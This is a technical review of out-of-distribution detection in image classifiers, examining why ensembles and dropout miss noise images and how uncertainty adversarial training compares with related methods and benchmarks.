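Hein and colleagues say their theorem does not directly apply to images, because pixel values are bounded. Everett and colleagues used pixel values from 0 to 1 in most of their experiments, so an image multiplied by 30 would no longer be a valid image. The theorem can't explain why an ensemble accepts a noise image whose pixels all lie within the normal range.

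They showed that limits on pixel values don't guarantee low confidence. They generated images of uniform random noise and multiplied each one by the smallest factor that made a network 99.9% confident. They also rescaled noise in this way, reduced all values above 1 to 1, and counted how many images still received a confidence above 95%.

| Training data | Median factor | Confident after cutting back to the pixel range |
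|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5 | 98.7% |
| SVHN | 28.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 99.8% |

Most of the valid images in the last column are nearly blank. Multiplying uniform noise by 8.1 turns every pixel that started above 0.12 white, which is 88% of the image. At the median factor for SVHN, 96% of the image is white. The experiment shows that meaningless images within the valid pixel range can get confident predictions, but it took a search to find them.

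Hein and colleagues got a similar result with a more direct search. They started from smoothed noise images and used an optimiser to change each pixel by up to 0.3 to maximise confidence. Average confidence on the unaltered noise was 0.46 for MNIST and 0.83 for CIFAR-10. On the altered images it was 1.000 for all four networks, although the images still did not look like digits or photographs.

These measurements, each of a single network's confidence, show that every network is confident in some regions of the space of valid images. But for MI to be low in such a region, all five networks would have to be confident about the same class there.

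### Holes in dropout's uncertainty

Smith and Gal found nonsense images on which a dropout network's predictions agree. They searched a two-dimensional map of digit-like images made with a variational autoencoder, which consists of one network that compresses each MNIST digit into two numbers and another that turns any two numbers into an image. They chose points all over the map, decoded each into an image and calculated the MI of a separate dropout classifier for that image.

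MI was low near the training digits, as it should be, and rose in many places farther away. But the map also had "holes" of low MI far from any training digit, where the decoded images were meaningless. The network confidently classified one shapeless image as a 2. Smith and Gal attribute this to dropout sampling weights around only one solution, so its passes share that solution's errors.

Testing this explanation requires a closer approximation to the true posterior. In *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, Gal and Smith (2018) used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a sampling method that many researchers regard as the gold standard for Bayesian neural networks. HMC is slow, so it is practical only for small networks and datasets.

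They first checked whether HMC's uncertainty rises away from the data. Nobody knows how probable an image is under the distribution of real handwritten digits, so they constructed a dataset for which they could calculate this. They placed a small Gaussian bump at the position of each 0, 1 and 4 on a two-dimensional map of MNIST, drew 5,000 points from the resulting density, and decoded them into training images. HMC's MI was strongly related to the known density and was higher for less probable images.

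They then trained both kinds of model on real MNIST digits and compared them across the map. Dropout's MI broadly followed HMC's, but it had holes where it was zero and HMC's was clearly positive. An ensemble of dropout networks filled some of these holes, and an ensemble without dropout had more holes than the dropout ensemble. This agrees with Everett and colleagues' results, in which dropout ensembles detected more than the same networks with dropout off.

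There is little doubt that the holes exist, since they have been observed, but the maps don't show how common they are. Gal and Smith describe the three images they show as cherry-picked, and propose searching the map for distant points with low MI to attack a dropout network. The maps contain only images that the decoder can produce. A decoder trained on digits produces smooth strokes and smudges, so pixel-by-pixel noise is probably nowhere on the map. Holes are therefore a plausible cause of missed noise, but the maps don't demonstrate that they cause it.

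Exact Bayesian inference would not necessarily solve the problem, because in some Bayesian models uncertainty rises too slowly away from the data, or not at all. Gal and Smith prove that an "idealised" Bayesian network has no adversarial examples, a term they define to include meaningless images that receive a confident label. But their definition of an idealised network requires, among other things, that its MI be high everywhere except close to the training images and permitted variations of them. They stress that they have not proved that any such network exists.

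Their HMC network was more robust to attacks than an ordinary network but less robust to unstructured noise. When an attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.1, the attack changed the label of 14% of images for the HMC network and 52% for the ordinary one. Unstructured noise of the same size changed 10% of labels for the HMC network and 3% for the ordinary one.

### Estimating disagreement from few predictions

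Even if the possible weight settings disagree about an image, a sample of five may estimate the disagreement poorly. Smith and Gal show that the variance of the predictions, summed over classes, is the leading term in a series expansion of MI. In the earlier two-class examples, this variance is close to MI for the mildly split ensemble (0.077 versus 0.079) and further below it for the sharply split one (0.461 versus 0.618). The known errors in estimating a variance are therefore a rough guide to the errors in estimating MI.

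If $n$ independent draws come from a normal distribution, the relative standard error of their estimated variance is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{n-1}}$$

which is 71% for 5 draws and 20% for 50. Real class probabilities are not normally distributed, especially when they crowd near 0 and 1, so these figures are only approximate.

Random errors of this size do the most harm at a low FPR, because some ID images get high scores by chance, which raises the threshold. Suppose the predictions have a true variance of 1 for every ID image and 4 for every OOD image.

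| Independent predictions | Threshold for a 1% FPR | OOD images caught |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.3 | 51% |
| 50 | 1.5 | more than 99.9% |

With unlimited predictions, any threshold between 1 and 4 would separate the two groups perfectly. With only five predictions, the detector misses half of the OOD images, even though the networks' true disagreement is four times as large for them as for in-distribution images.

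A dropout ensemble's 50 predictions, ten from each of five networks, provide less information than 50 independent ones because passes through the same network share its weights. If half of the total variance lies between networks and half between passes through the same network, the relative error is about 37%. If nine tenths lies between networks, the error is about 63%, not much better than with five predictions. Fixing this requires more networks, not just more passes through each.

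Everett and colleagues instead suspect that their deep ensemble failed because it approximated the posterior too crudely. Such an approximation can be systematically wrong, whereas sampling error makes the score too high for some images and too low for others. If training rarely reaches the solutions whose predictions on noise would differ, every new ensemble of five will miss them.

The results for CIFAR-10 against noise suggest that sampling error was not the only cause. The same five adversarially trained networks detected about 6% of the noise images on average with dropout off, and 100% with dropout on. In the simple variance model, five predictions detect 6% of OOD images if the variance for those images is 1.65 times that for ID images. At the same ratio, 50 independent predictions would detect only about 50%. If the model is roughly right, dropout must also have widened the real difference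 in variance between noise and photographs.

No one has tested either explanation directly. One test could be to train several ensembles of five networks with new random seeds and compare which images they miss. The ensembles should miss different images if the cause is sampling error, and the same images if it is a shared blind spot.

### The most disputed ordinary images

When the FPR limit is 1%, a few unusual ID images can make the detector fail on every kind of OOD input. Suppose that ID and OOD scores follow normal distributions with means three standard deviations apart, except that a small share of ID images score higher than any OOD image. If that share is more than 1%, any threshold that meets the FPR limit is too high to flag any OOD image.

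| Share of ID images with extreme scores | OOD images caught at a 1% FPR | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 0.983 |
| 0.5% | 66% | 0.978 |
| 0.9% | 47% | 0.974 |
| 1% | 0% | 0.973 |

The effect follows from arithmetic. It is less certain which ordinary images get extreme scores, particularly for MI, since ambiguity alone should not raise MI.

Smith and Gal tested this by blending pairs of digits in two ways. Blending them on the autoencoder's map produced plausible but ambiguous digits, such as a shape between two classes, while blending the same pairs pixel by pixel produced overlaid images unlike anything in the training data. Predictive entropy rose in both cases, but MI stayed roughly level for the plausible blends and peaked for the overlaid ones. The halfway points between 3,000 random pairs of digits showed the same pattern.

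Smith and Gal saw a larger gap between the two scores when the task was to detect photographs of cats and dogs that an attack had altered. For one attack, the AUROC was 0.07 for a dropout network's entropy and 0.73 for its MI. They suspect that many of the unaltered photographs were ambiguous and therefore had high entropy. However, the attacks also tend to make predictions more confident, which lowers the entropy of the altered images and could explain much of the gap.

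Ambiguity can still raise MI when the training set has few examples of it. A digit that could be a 1 or a 7 has zero MI only if all the networks learn the same probabilities for it. They would learn these probabilities from hundreds of similar digits, some labeled 1 and others labeled 7. If the training set has only two or three such digits, each network may confidently predict one label, and the label may differ between networks. The networks then disagree sharply, which is supposed to indicate an unfamiliar image.

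Wrong labels in the training set could have a similar effect. One network may memorise a mislabelled image while another ignores it, and they may then disagree about ordinary images that look like it. A wrong label on a test image does not change its score, because the detector never uses that label. Some test images may also belong to none of the classes, and flagging them would be correct even though the test counts it as a false alarm.

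These are conjectures about the results of Everett and colleagues, who give no examples of the hundred or so MNIST digits that scored higher than most of the noise. Inspecting those digits would be an easy check. If many were illegible or mislabelled, cleaning the test data would improve the measured performance without changing the networks.

### Is label uncertainty the wrong quantity?

Li and colleagues make the more fundamental objection that a classifier's uncertainty is about which of its labels fits an input, whereas the detector has to determine whether the input comes from a different distribution. Inputs from a different distribution often do have uncertain labels, but a classifier trained on dogs and cats can label an airplane with low uncertainty if the airplane shares the features that separate the two classes. Better estimates of label uncertainty would not reveal that the airplane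 is out of distribution.

Their evidence includes the "Striped" category of the Textures dataset. ImageNet classifiers were about as certain on these pictures as on ordinary ImageNet photographs, and every uncertainty score tested separated the two groups little better than chance. ImageNet includes striped things such as zebras, so stripes alone may be good evidence for one of its labels.

Li and colleagues report a similar failure in language. They used BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Its accuracy on its own dataset, Multi-NLI, was 96.3%. At a threshold that accepted 95% of Multi-NLI examples, it also accepted more than 95% of SNLI examples and more than 92% of QNLI examples. Random scores would accept 95%. The SNLI result may not be a failure, though, because SNLI poses the same task with different sentences.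 Under the narrower definition of OOD, a model that can label those sentences should accept them.

Li and colleagues also measured how much of the necessary information is missing from a network's features. They trained a linear classifier on the features of both ID and OOD images, though no real detector would have examples of both. Even with features from DINOv2, a large vision model pretrained on images from across the internet, the classifier's AUROC was below 0.95 when separating ImageNet from the similar-looking ImageNet-OOD. They call the shortfall irreducible, but the limit applies only to linear classifiers that use one network's features. A nonlinear classifier might do better, and so might an ensemble, since each member has its own features.

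They also argue that epistemic uncertainty vanishes for every input as the amount of ID data grows without limit, because the posterior collapses onto one setting of the weights. OOD inputs would still exist, so they conclude that epistemic uncertainty is not the right quantity for detecting them.

The argument is weakest in assuming that the posterior must collapse. Unlimited ID data would determine what the network does on ID inputs, but not necessarily what it does on other inputs. For example, a linear classifier might be trained on images of digits whose top-left pixel is always black. The weight on this pixel is always multiplied by 0 during training, so it has no effect on any training prediction. Even after a billion digits, its posterior is the same as its prior. If a new image has a white pixel in that corner, different plausible weights give different predictions, so MI is positive.

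Real networks are somewhere between this example and full collapse. A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position, so it has no separate weight for the corner pixel. What it learns from the middle of the digits also determines its response in the corner. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, would push an unused weight to zero in every member of an ensemble, and the members would then agree about the white corner without any data to justify it. Networks can agree about unfamiliar inputs because of their shared design and training, however much ID data they are trained on.

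Li and colleagues illustrate the collapse with fixed features from a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. They fitted only a last layer to tell airplanes, dogs and trucks apart, with a Laplace approximation for its weights. As they added training data, the posterior narrowed, and OOD detection worsened until it approached that of a single network. This model favours their argument because it has only about 1,500 weights to fit, and ID data can determine nearly all of them. In a full ensemble, each network also learns its own features, and the full ensemble in *probly* did far better on CIFAR-10 than the subensemble with shared features.

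Even a complete collapse need not ruin a detector, because a detector depends on the ranking of the scores and not on their size. For a last layer on fixed features, with $N$ training examples, the posterior variance of a logit at feature vector $\phi$ is roughly

$$v(\phi) \approx \frac{1}{N}\,\phi^\top C^{-1} \phi$$

where $C$ describes how the features vary in the training data. Ten times as much data makes the variance ten times smaller for familiar and unfamiliar images alike. If MI falls from 0.010 to 0.001 for a typical ID image and from 0.040 to 0.004 for an OOD image, an operator can lower the threshold by the same factor and catch as many OOD images as before.

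The decline that Li and colleagues observed probably reflects their choice of score. They plot the highest class probability of the averaged prediction, which approaches a single network's value as the posterior narrows. They can't have used MI for this comparison, because a single network's MI is zero for every input. A last-layer model can't show whether full ensembles become worse at a 1% FPR as the training set grows, so this needs to be tested experimentally.

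Their broader objection is still strong. It requires only that the networks sometimes agree about unfamiliar images, not that MI vanish. The low scores on natural OOD data show that the networks often do agree.

### What does a noise test measure?

Different kinds of noise can give opposite results, even though noise seems like an ideal test because it clearly doesn't belong to any class of digits or animals.

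Everett and colleagues describe their noise as Gaussian and took it from FakeData, a dataset class in PyTorch's image library, torchvision. According to PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.datasets.fakedata*, the class returns random images in the format of PIL, a Python image library. Debian's *fakedata.py*, a copy of the same file, shows that the class draws every pixel value from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then converts the result to an image.

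An ordinary PIL image stores brightness as whole numbers from 0 to 255, which correspond to values between 0 and 1. About two thirds of the Gaussian draws lie outside that range, so the conversion has to change them. If it cuts them off at the limits, half of all values become 0 and 16% become 1. If it wraps them around, so that a value just above the maximum becomes a very low one, the values are spread almost evenly between 0 and 1. Either way, the network does not receive Gaussian noise, and every pixel is within the range of an ordinary image.

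Noise images of this kind are also very similar to each other. An image the size of an MNIST digit has 784 pixels, and if these are independent, average brightness varies between images with a standard deviation of only 0.010 to 0.014, depending on the conversion. Convolutional networks combine information from many positions, so they may give nearly all of these images similar scores. Thousands of noise images may therefore test a detector little more than one would. Similar scores would also explain why the TPR of the ordinary dropout ensemble on MNIST fell so steeply at an FPR of about 1%, since a small change in the threshold would move past most of the noise images at once.

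Hein and colleagues made their noise images differently. Half were uniform noise, and half were training images with their pixels shuffled. They then blurred the images and stretched the contrast to fill the pixel range. The table gives the AUROC of a single, normally trained network's confidence on this noise and on two sets of photographs.

| Training data | Noise | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
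| MNIST | 0.998 | not tested | not tested |
| SVHN | 0.943 | 0.935 | ID |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.827 | 0.856 | 0.850 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.672 | ID | 0.710 |

For the networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, noise was harder to detect than photographs from another dataset, so noise is not always the easiest OOD input to detect.

The MNIST result is the opposite of what Everett and colleagues found. An AUROC of 0.998 leaves an area of about 0.002 above the ROC curve. Even if all of that area lay at FPRs below 1%, the average TPR there would be at least 75% after allowing for rounding, and the standardised partial AUC would be at least 0.87. Everett and colleagues report a standardised partial AUC of 0.50 for the same type of score, maximum softmax, on the same digits. The blurring may explain the difference, but the networks also differed, and Hein and colleagues trained theirs for 100 epochs instead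 of ten and used weight decay.

If a detector accepts random noise as familiar, an operator cannot rely on its score to measure distance from the training data, and the detector may also accept the output of a broken camera. The result applies to the particular noise, network and threshold tested, so a paper should specify all three.

Passing a noise test is much weaker evidence. In one experiment, Hein and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to give low confidence on noise, which raised its AUROC on fresh noise of the same kind from 0.827 to 1.000. Its AUROC on images of house numbers also rose, from 0.850 to 0.978, but on CIFAR-100, whose images are more similar to CIFAR-10's, it fell slightly from 0.856 to 0.850. When an optimiser altered the noise by at most 0.3 per pixel, the AUROC was 0.032, meaning that the network almost always gave higher confidence to the altered noise than to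 real photographs.

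## How does adversarial training on epistemic uncertainty work?

Everett and colleagues tried to train the networks in their ensembles to disagree more about unfamiliar images. Their method, uncertainty adversarial training (UAT), slightly alters each training image in a way that should reduce the networks' disagreement, then penalises the networks unless their disagreement grows. It adapts a technique for defending classifiers against deliberately altered images.

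### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that adversarial examples work because many small changes add up. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of the 784 pixels in an MNIST digit, and the weights have an average magnitude of 0.05. Changing every pixel by 0.02, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, raises the score by 784 × 0.05 × 0.02, or about 0.78, though no single pixel changes noticeably. If each pixel instead changes by 0.02 in a random direction, the effects mostly cancel out. When all the weights have the same magnitude, such a change typically moves the score only 1/28 as far, because √784 = 28.

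A neural network is not a weighted sum, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that it is close enough to one for the same calculation to work. Let $\mathcal{L}(x)$ be the classification loss, which is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. For a small change $\delta$ to the image,

$$\mathcal{L}(x+\delta) \approx \mathcal{L}(x) + \sum_i \delta_i \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x_i}$$

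If no pixel may change by more than $\epsilon$, the sum is largest when every pixel changes by exactly $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. This gives the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$x' = x + \epsilon\, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x))$$

One backward pass through the network gives the slopes for all the pixels, so the method takes little compute. With $\epsilon = 0.25$, it made one network misclassify 89.4% of MNIST test digits.

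Ordinary adversarial training adds such images to the training data with their original, correct labels. Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight to the loss on the original image and the loss on the altered one, and computed new alterations as the weights changed. The error rate on altered digits fell to 17.9%. When they trained with random noise of the same size instead, the error rate stayed between 86% and 91%.

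The label adversarial training (LAT) that Everett and colleagues use as a baseline works this way, and each of the five networks trains separately.

### Lowering the ensemble's disagreement

The Uncertainty Fast Gradient Sign Method (UFGSM) replaces the loss with $U(x)$, the mutual information (MI) of the whole ensemble, and reverses the sign:

$$x' = x - \epsilon\, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x U(x))$$

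The minus sign makes the step go downhill, so for a small $\epsilon$

$$U(x') \approx U(x) - \epsilon \sum_i \left|\frac{\partial U}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

For example, if the slopes for 784 pixels have an average magnitude of 0.0026 and $\epsilon$ is 0.01, MI should fall by about 0.02 nats, perhaps from 0.05 to 0.03. A negative $\epsilon$ would raise MI.

The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes a version of FGSM with a minus sign, a targeted attack that lowers the loss for a label the attacker has chosen. UFGSM requires no label, because MI depends only on the networks' predictions. Everett and colleagues distinguish UFGSM from an attack that raises predictive entropy, which Manunza and colleagues (2021) invented and used to make labels more robust.

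An attacker could apply UFGSM to an OOD image to evade the detector. Everett and colleagues apply UFGSM only to ID images during training.

### The training algorithm

For each batch of training images, UAT has five steps:

1. Each network predicts the labels of the original images. The average of the five cross-entropy losses, the usual loss for classifiers, is the first part of the total loss.
2. The algorithm draws one value of $\epsilon$ at random between 0 and 0.02.
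3. It computes the ensemble's MI for the original images and applies UFGSM to them with this $\epsilon$.
4. It computes the MI of the altered images and adds a penalty that depends on the change.
5. It updates the weights of all five networks to lower the total loss.

With $K$ classes, the penalty for an image is

$$5\left[\frac{U(x') - U(x)}{\ln K} - \frac{\epsilon}{0.02}\right]^2$$

The first fraction is the actual change in MI as a share of $\ln K$, the highest possible entropy. The second is the target change, which rises from 0 for an unaltered image to 1 at the largest $\epsilon$. The factor of 5 weights the penalty relative to the classification loss, and Everett and colleagues used it in every experiment.

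The largest change, 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, is only about five of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. For ImageNet, Everett and colleagues rescaled the pixels to suit the pretrained networks. If they applied the same $\epsilon$ after rescaling, the largest change was only about one brightness step.

UAT draws $\epsilon$ at random partly because Cai and colleagues (2018) found that networks trained only against strong attacks did not stay robust against weaker ones. It also needs a range of values to train the networks so that their disagreement grows gradually.

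The description of the method is inconsistent about which images count towards the classification loss. According to the text, every network trains on an equal mixture of original and UFGSM images, which suggests that both count. In the algorithm and the equations, the classification loss uses only the original images, and the UFGSM images appear only in the penalty. The difference matters because a classification loss on the UFGSM images would push all five networks towards the correct label, which is the opposite of the penalty's intended effect.

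### What the penalty asks for

Take a ten-class problem, so that $\ln K = 2.303$, and suppose that $\epsilon$ is 0.01. UFGSM has lowered MI from 0.05 to 0.03, as intended. The change is −0.02 nats, or −0.0087 as a share of $\ln K$. The penalty asks for a share of 0.5, a rise of 1.15 nats. It is therefore

$$5 \times (-0.0087 - 0.5)^2 \approx 1.29$$

For comparison, a classifier that gives all ten classes equal probability has a cross-entropy loss of 2.30, so the penalty is a large part of the total loss.

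The fall in MI added very little to the penalty, which came almost entirely from the lack of a rise. The penalty would still have been 1.25 if the alteration had left MI unchanged. A rise of 0.58 nats would have reduced it to about 0.31, but beyond a rise of 1.15 nats it would have started to grow again, because the penalty also discourages too much disagreement.

A step that should lower MI can raise it only if MI curves upwards near the image. MI then resembles a valley along the direction of the step. If the image is on the valley's side, a short step goes downhill. If the image is almost at the bottom, the same step crosses the bottom and climbs the other side. In a symmetrical valley, the step ends higher than it started only if the bottom is less than halfway along the step. Since $\epsilon$ can be close to 0, the penalty pushes the bottom towards the training image, which would make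 the image a local minimum of uncertainty.

The networks can reduce the penalty either by raising MI for the altered image or by lowering it for the original. Lowering it can reduce the penalty only slightly, because the original's MI started at just 0.05. Any reduction in MI could still help at a 1% false-positive rate, where the ordinary images with the highest MI set the threshold. But the penalty applies only to training images, and the threshold depends on new ones.

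At the largest $\epsilon$, the penalty's target is an MI increase of $\ln K$. Since MI cannot exceed $\ln K$, this is possible only if it starts at 0. To reach $\ln K$ on the altered image, each prediction must assign all its probability to one class, and the predictions must be split evenly among all the classes. With ten classes, nine out of ten predictions would be wrong, even though the image looks unchanged to a person.

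Smaller values of $\epsilon$ are less extreme. A rise from zero to 1.15 nats could mean that about 74% of the predictions are certain of the correct class and the rest are spread evenly over the other nine, in which case the averaged prediction would still be correct.

Five networks without dropout can't reach the largest target. The MI of $N$ equally weighted predictions is at most $\ln N$, so five predictions allow at most $\ln 5 = 1.61$ nats, which is 70% of the largest target for ten classes, $\ln 10$. At any $\epsilon$ above 0.014, the target MI is higher than the ensemble can produce, and at 0.02 the penalty can't fall below 0.45. Dropout removes this limit for ten classes if each network makes enough passes. For the 200 classes of the ImageNet experiment, even 50 predictions allow at most 3.91 nats, but the largest target is 5.30. Everett and colleagues specify ten passes per network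 for testing but no number for training.

### Why the networks train together

The members of an ordinary deep ensemble can train on separate machines because each has its own loss. With UAT, the direction of the UFGSM step and the size of the penalty both depend on the predictions of all five networks, so updating one network requires the predictions of the others. Everett and colleagues therefore kept all five on the same processor, except for ImageNet, where they had to divide each batch among four processors.

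Joint training also changes what MI means. Members of an ordinary ensemble disagree where the training data don't determine the prediction, but members of a UAT ensemble disagree partly because the loss rewards it. Everett and colleagues compare this training to calibrating the uncertainty. It may well produce a better detector, but the resulting MI is a weaker guide to what the ensemble would learn from more data.

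### Why it needs no unfamiliar examples

UAT generates unfamiliar inputs from the training images. For each one, $\epsilon$ sets how uncertain the ensemble should be, so nobody has to collect OOD images or guess what they will look like. Goodfellow and colleagues compare ordinary adversarial training to asking for labels on new inputs and copying each label from a nearby training example. UAT instead assigns each new input an uncertainty based on its distance from that example.

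Everett and colleagues want MI to grow with an image's distance from the ID data, where distance means the largest change in any pixel. But the penalty measures distance from a single training image. A photograph with every pixel slightly darkened can be at distance $\epsilon$ from the original and still be an ordinary photograph. To cover more of the variation among ordinary images, they also train on randomly cropped and rotated images, and on mirror images for some datasets, but none of these changes adjusts brightness.

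The penalty also tests only one direction at a time. Even if each pixel can only go up or down by $\epsilon$, there are $2^{784}$ possible directions for an MNIST digit. The direction changes as the networks learn, so training tests more than one, but it can't test them all.

A more serious gap is that the penalty applies only within a distance of 0.02. Many pixels in a picture of a shirt differ from those in any handwritten digit by far more than that. UAT can detect the shirt only if the disagreement it teaches near the digits extends to images much farther away, and the loss doesn't ensure this.

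The networks might also learn to recognise the alteration. UFGSM normally changes every pixel by the same amount, up or down, which gives an image a faint speckle. The algorithm also has no step that keeps pixel values between 0 and 1. Much of an MNIST digit's background is exactly 0, so some of it becomes slightly negative, which never happens in an ordinary digit. Networks that disagreed whenever they detected negative values would reduce the penalty without learning anything about digits.

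### The opposite request

*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) included adversarial training in the original deep-ensemble recipe to make predictions change more smoothly around the training data. Training each network involves altering its training images with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), with the perturbation size $\epsilon$ set to 1% of each input's range, and adding the classification loss on the altered images to the loss on the originals. The networks train independently and need no outside data.

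This step penalises a network for giving the correct label a low probability on the altered image. If all the networks learn to avoid this penalty, they agree on that image and MI is 0. LAT is therefore meant to extend the familiar region around each ID training image, whereas UAT is meant to end that region at about the same distance by training the networks to disagree there. Both methods train on slightly altered ID images, but UAT's alterations usually point in a different direction.

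### Low confidence on noise and outliers

Hein and colleagues started from noise instead of training images. Because a network trained to give low confidence on noise could still be confident about slightly altered noise, they developed adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET), which minimises

$$\text{classification loss} + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_z\left[\max_{\|u-z\|_\infty \le 0.3}\; \max_k\, \ln p_k(u)\right]$$

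Here $z$ is a noise image, $u$ is an altered version of it in which no pixel has changed by more than 0.3, and $p_k(u)$ is the probability of class $k$. At each update, an optimiser takes 40 small steps to find the version of the noise that makes the network as confident as possible. The second term then penalises that confidence. Half of each batch is noise because $\lambda$ is 1. ACET needs no real OOD images, but unlike UAT, it requires someone to choose the kind of noise.

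Outlier exposure uses real data instead. In *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) trained classifiers to assign equal probability to every class on unaltered images from a large auxiliary dataset. For CIFAR-10, they used 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection from the web, after removing every image that also appeared in the CIFAR datasets. The test outliers came from other datasets, so the method does not require knowing exactly which outliers will appear.

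They also tried images distorted with noise as outliers. The classifier quickly memorised the noise pattern and became no better at detecting new kinds of OOD input. UFGSM's alterations are harder to memorise than a fixed kind of noise because they adapt to the current networks, but the result shows that a network can do well in this sort of training by learning a shortcut.

Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards Neural Networks That Provably Know When They Don't Know*, show that the same formula describes training a network to have low confidence on noise and on real outliers. Both methods add a second classification loss that treats every class as equally correct for an outlier, but they get their outliers from different sources. Meinke and Hein also searched small regions around noise images for confident predictions, and every earlier method they tested failed on at least one dataset.

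Their own method combines the network's prediction with one that gives every class equal probability. Two simple density models, one for ID images and one for outliers, set the weight of each. Far from the training data, the outlier model dominates, so the combined prediction provably approaches equal probabilities. UAT has no comparable guarantee at any distance.

### Teaching one network to imitate an ensemble

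The method most similar to UAT is an adversarial version of Prior Networks. In *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks*, Malinin and Gales train a single network whose outputs describe a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. This distribution takes the place of an ensemble's many predictions, and its MI can be computed from a formula without sampling.

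The distribution has one positive parameter per class, and larger parameters make it narrower. The training target for an ID image might be 101 for the correct class and 1 for every other class, while the target for an OOD image is 1 for every class. The loss measures how far the network's distribution is from the target. The standard version needs OOD training images, and Malinin and Gales used CIFAR-100 for a CIFAR-10 network.

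The adversarial version replaces these with ID images that a targeted FGSM attack has moved towards another class. The target might be 2 for the correct class and 1 for the others, so the network should still favour the correct class but with much more uncertainty. Like UAT, this method trains the network to be more uncertain on altered training images and needs no outside data, but it differs from UAT in using the same target for every altered image, however large the alteration.

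The methods differ most in what they treat as the ideal response. The table gives each method's ideal response for ten classes and the scores it would produce, in nats.

| Method | Ideal response to the altered image or outlier | Predictive entropy | MI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label adversarial training | Every network is certain of the correct class | 0 | 0 |
| ACET and outlier exposure | Every network gives each class a probability of 0.1 | 2.30 | 0 |
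| Adversarial Prior Network | A wide distribution that slightly favours the correct class | 2.27 | 0.34 |
| UAT at the largest $\epsilon$ | Every prediction is certain, but they are split evenly among the classes | 2.30 | 2.30 |

An ensemble of networks trained with outlier exposure should therefore not use MI as its score. If training worked perfectly, every network would give all classes equal probability on an outlier, and MI would be 0, as for a familiar image. Predictive entropy would still detect the outlier. The table also shows that the largest UAT target is extreme, since even the flat distribution that a Prior Network should give for an OOD image has an MI of only 0.37.

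### Altering the test image

In *AdvSCOD*, Qiao, Zhong and colleagues (2023) use adversarial alterations without changing the training. They build on SCOD, which estimates a trained network's epistemic uncertainty from the curvature of the network's outputs. They consider SCOD's estimate for a single input unstable, so they generate a few adversarial neighbours of the input and average the uncertainties. The method needs no outliers. Averaging should make the score steadier, but it can't create disagreement that the trained network lacks.

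### Does the direction matter?

A later method takes nearly the same step as UFGSM but starts from outliers. In 2025, Botschen, Kirchheim and Ortmeier, in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adversarial Outlier Exposure*, used a network's energy as the score:

$$E(x) = -\ln \sum_k e^{f_k(x)}$$

where $f_k(x)$ is the logit for class $k$. Familiar images tend to have low energy. The training step $x' = x - \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x E(x))$ makes an outlier look more familiar, and the loss then penalises the network for giving unequal class probabilities. The outliers are about 10,000 unrealistic images from an image generator trained only on the ID data, so the method needs a generator but no outside images.

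Botschen and colleagues also tried altering ID images to raise their energy while training the network to keep it low, which made performance significantly worse. This is not direct evidence against UAT, because UAT alters ID images to make them more familiar to the network and trains it to be more uncertain about them.

They ran another comparison that bears more directly on UAT, replacing the adversarial step with random noise. On CIFAR-100, the average AUROC of the energy score was 0.844 with unaltered outliers, 0.911 with random noise added and 0.937 with the adversarial step. On CIFAR-10 the three figures were 0.938, 0.966 and 0.968. Random noise therefore provided most of the gain on both datasets.

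Everett and colleagues did not test UAT with random alterations. In the worked example, an alteration that left MI unchanged would have had a penalty of 1.25, almost as much as the 1.29 for the UFGSM step, so random alterations would initially push the networks to disagree about as strongly. It is unknown whether that would be enough, or whether the networks would learn to recognise the noise.

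## Does uncertainty adversarial training improve detection, and at what cost?

Everett and colleagues tested UAT on ten dataset pairs. On unaltered images, it beat every baseline on seven pairs, tied with the best baseline on two and did worse on one. On OOD images that UFGSM had altered to lower the ensemble's MI, UAT scored highest on all ten pairs.

The table gives the standardised partial AUC up to an FPR of 1%. "Best baseline" is the other method that scored highest on each pair, and the middle column shows the clean scores converted to an average TPR.

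| ID data | OOD data | Best baseline, clean | UAT, clean | Average TPR, baseline → UAT | Best baseline, perturbed | UAT, perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 0.65 | 0.92 | 30% → 84% | 0.52 | 0.91 |
| MNIST | Noise | 0.55 | 1.00 | 10% → 100% | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 0.99 | 1.00 | 98% → 100% | 0.69 | 0.99 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Noise | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% → 100% | 0.73 | 1.00 |
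| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.75 | 0.68 | 50% → 36% | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| CIFAR-10 | Noise | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% → 100% | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 50% → 94% | 0.51 | 0.95 |
| SVHN | Noise | 0.89 | 1.00 | 78% → 100% | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | Adaptiope | 0.53 | 0.58 | 6% → 16% | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | Noise | 0.77 | 0.91 | 54% → 82% | 0.61 | 0.75 |

Some gains are large. With uncertainty adversarial training, the ensemble trained on digits detected 84% of clothing images on average, up from 30%, and the one trained on house numbers detected 94% of CIFAR-10 photographs, up from 50%.

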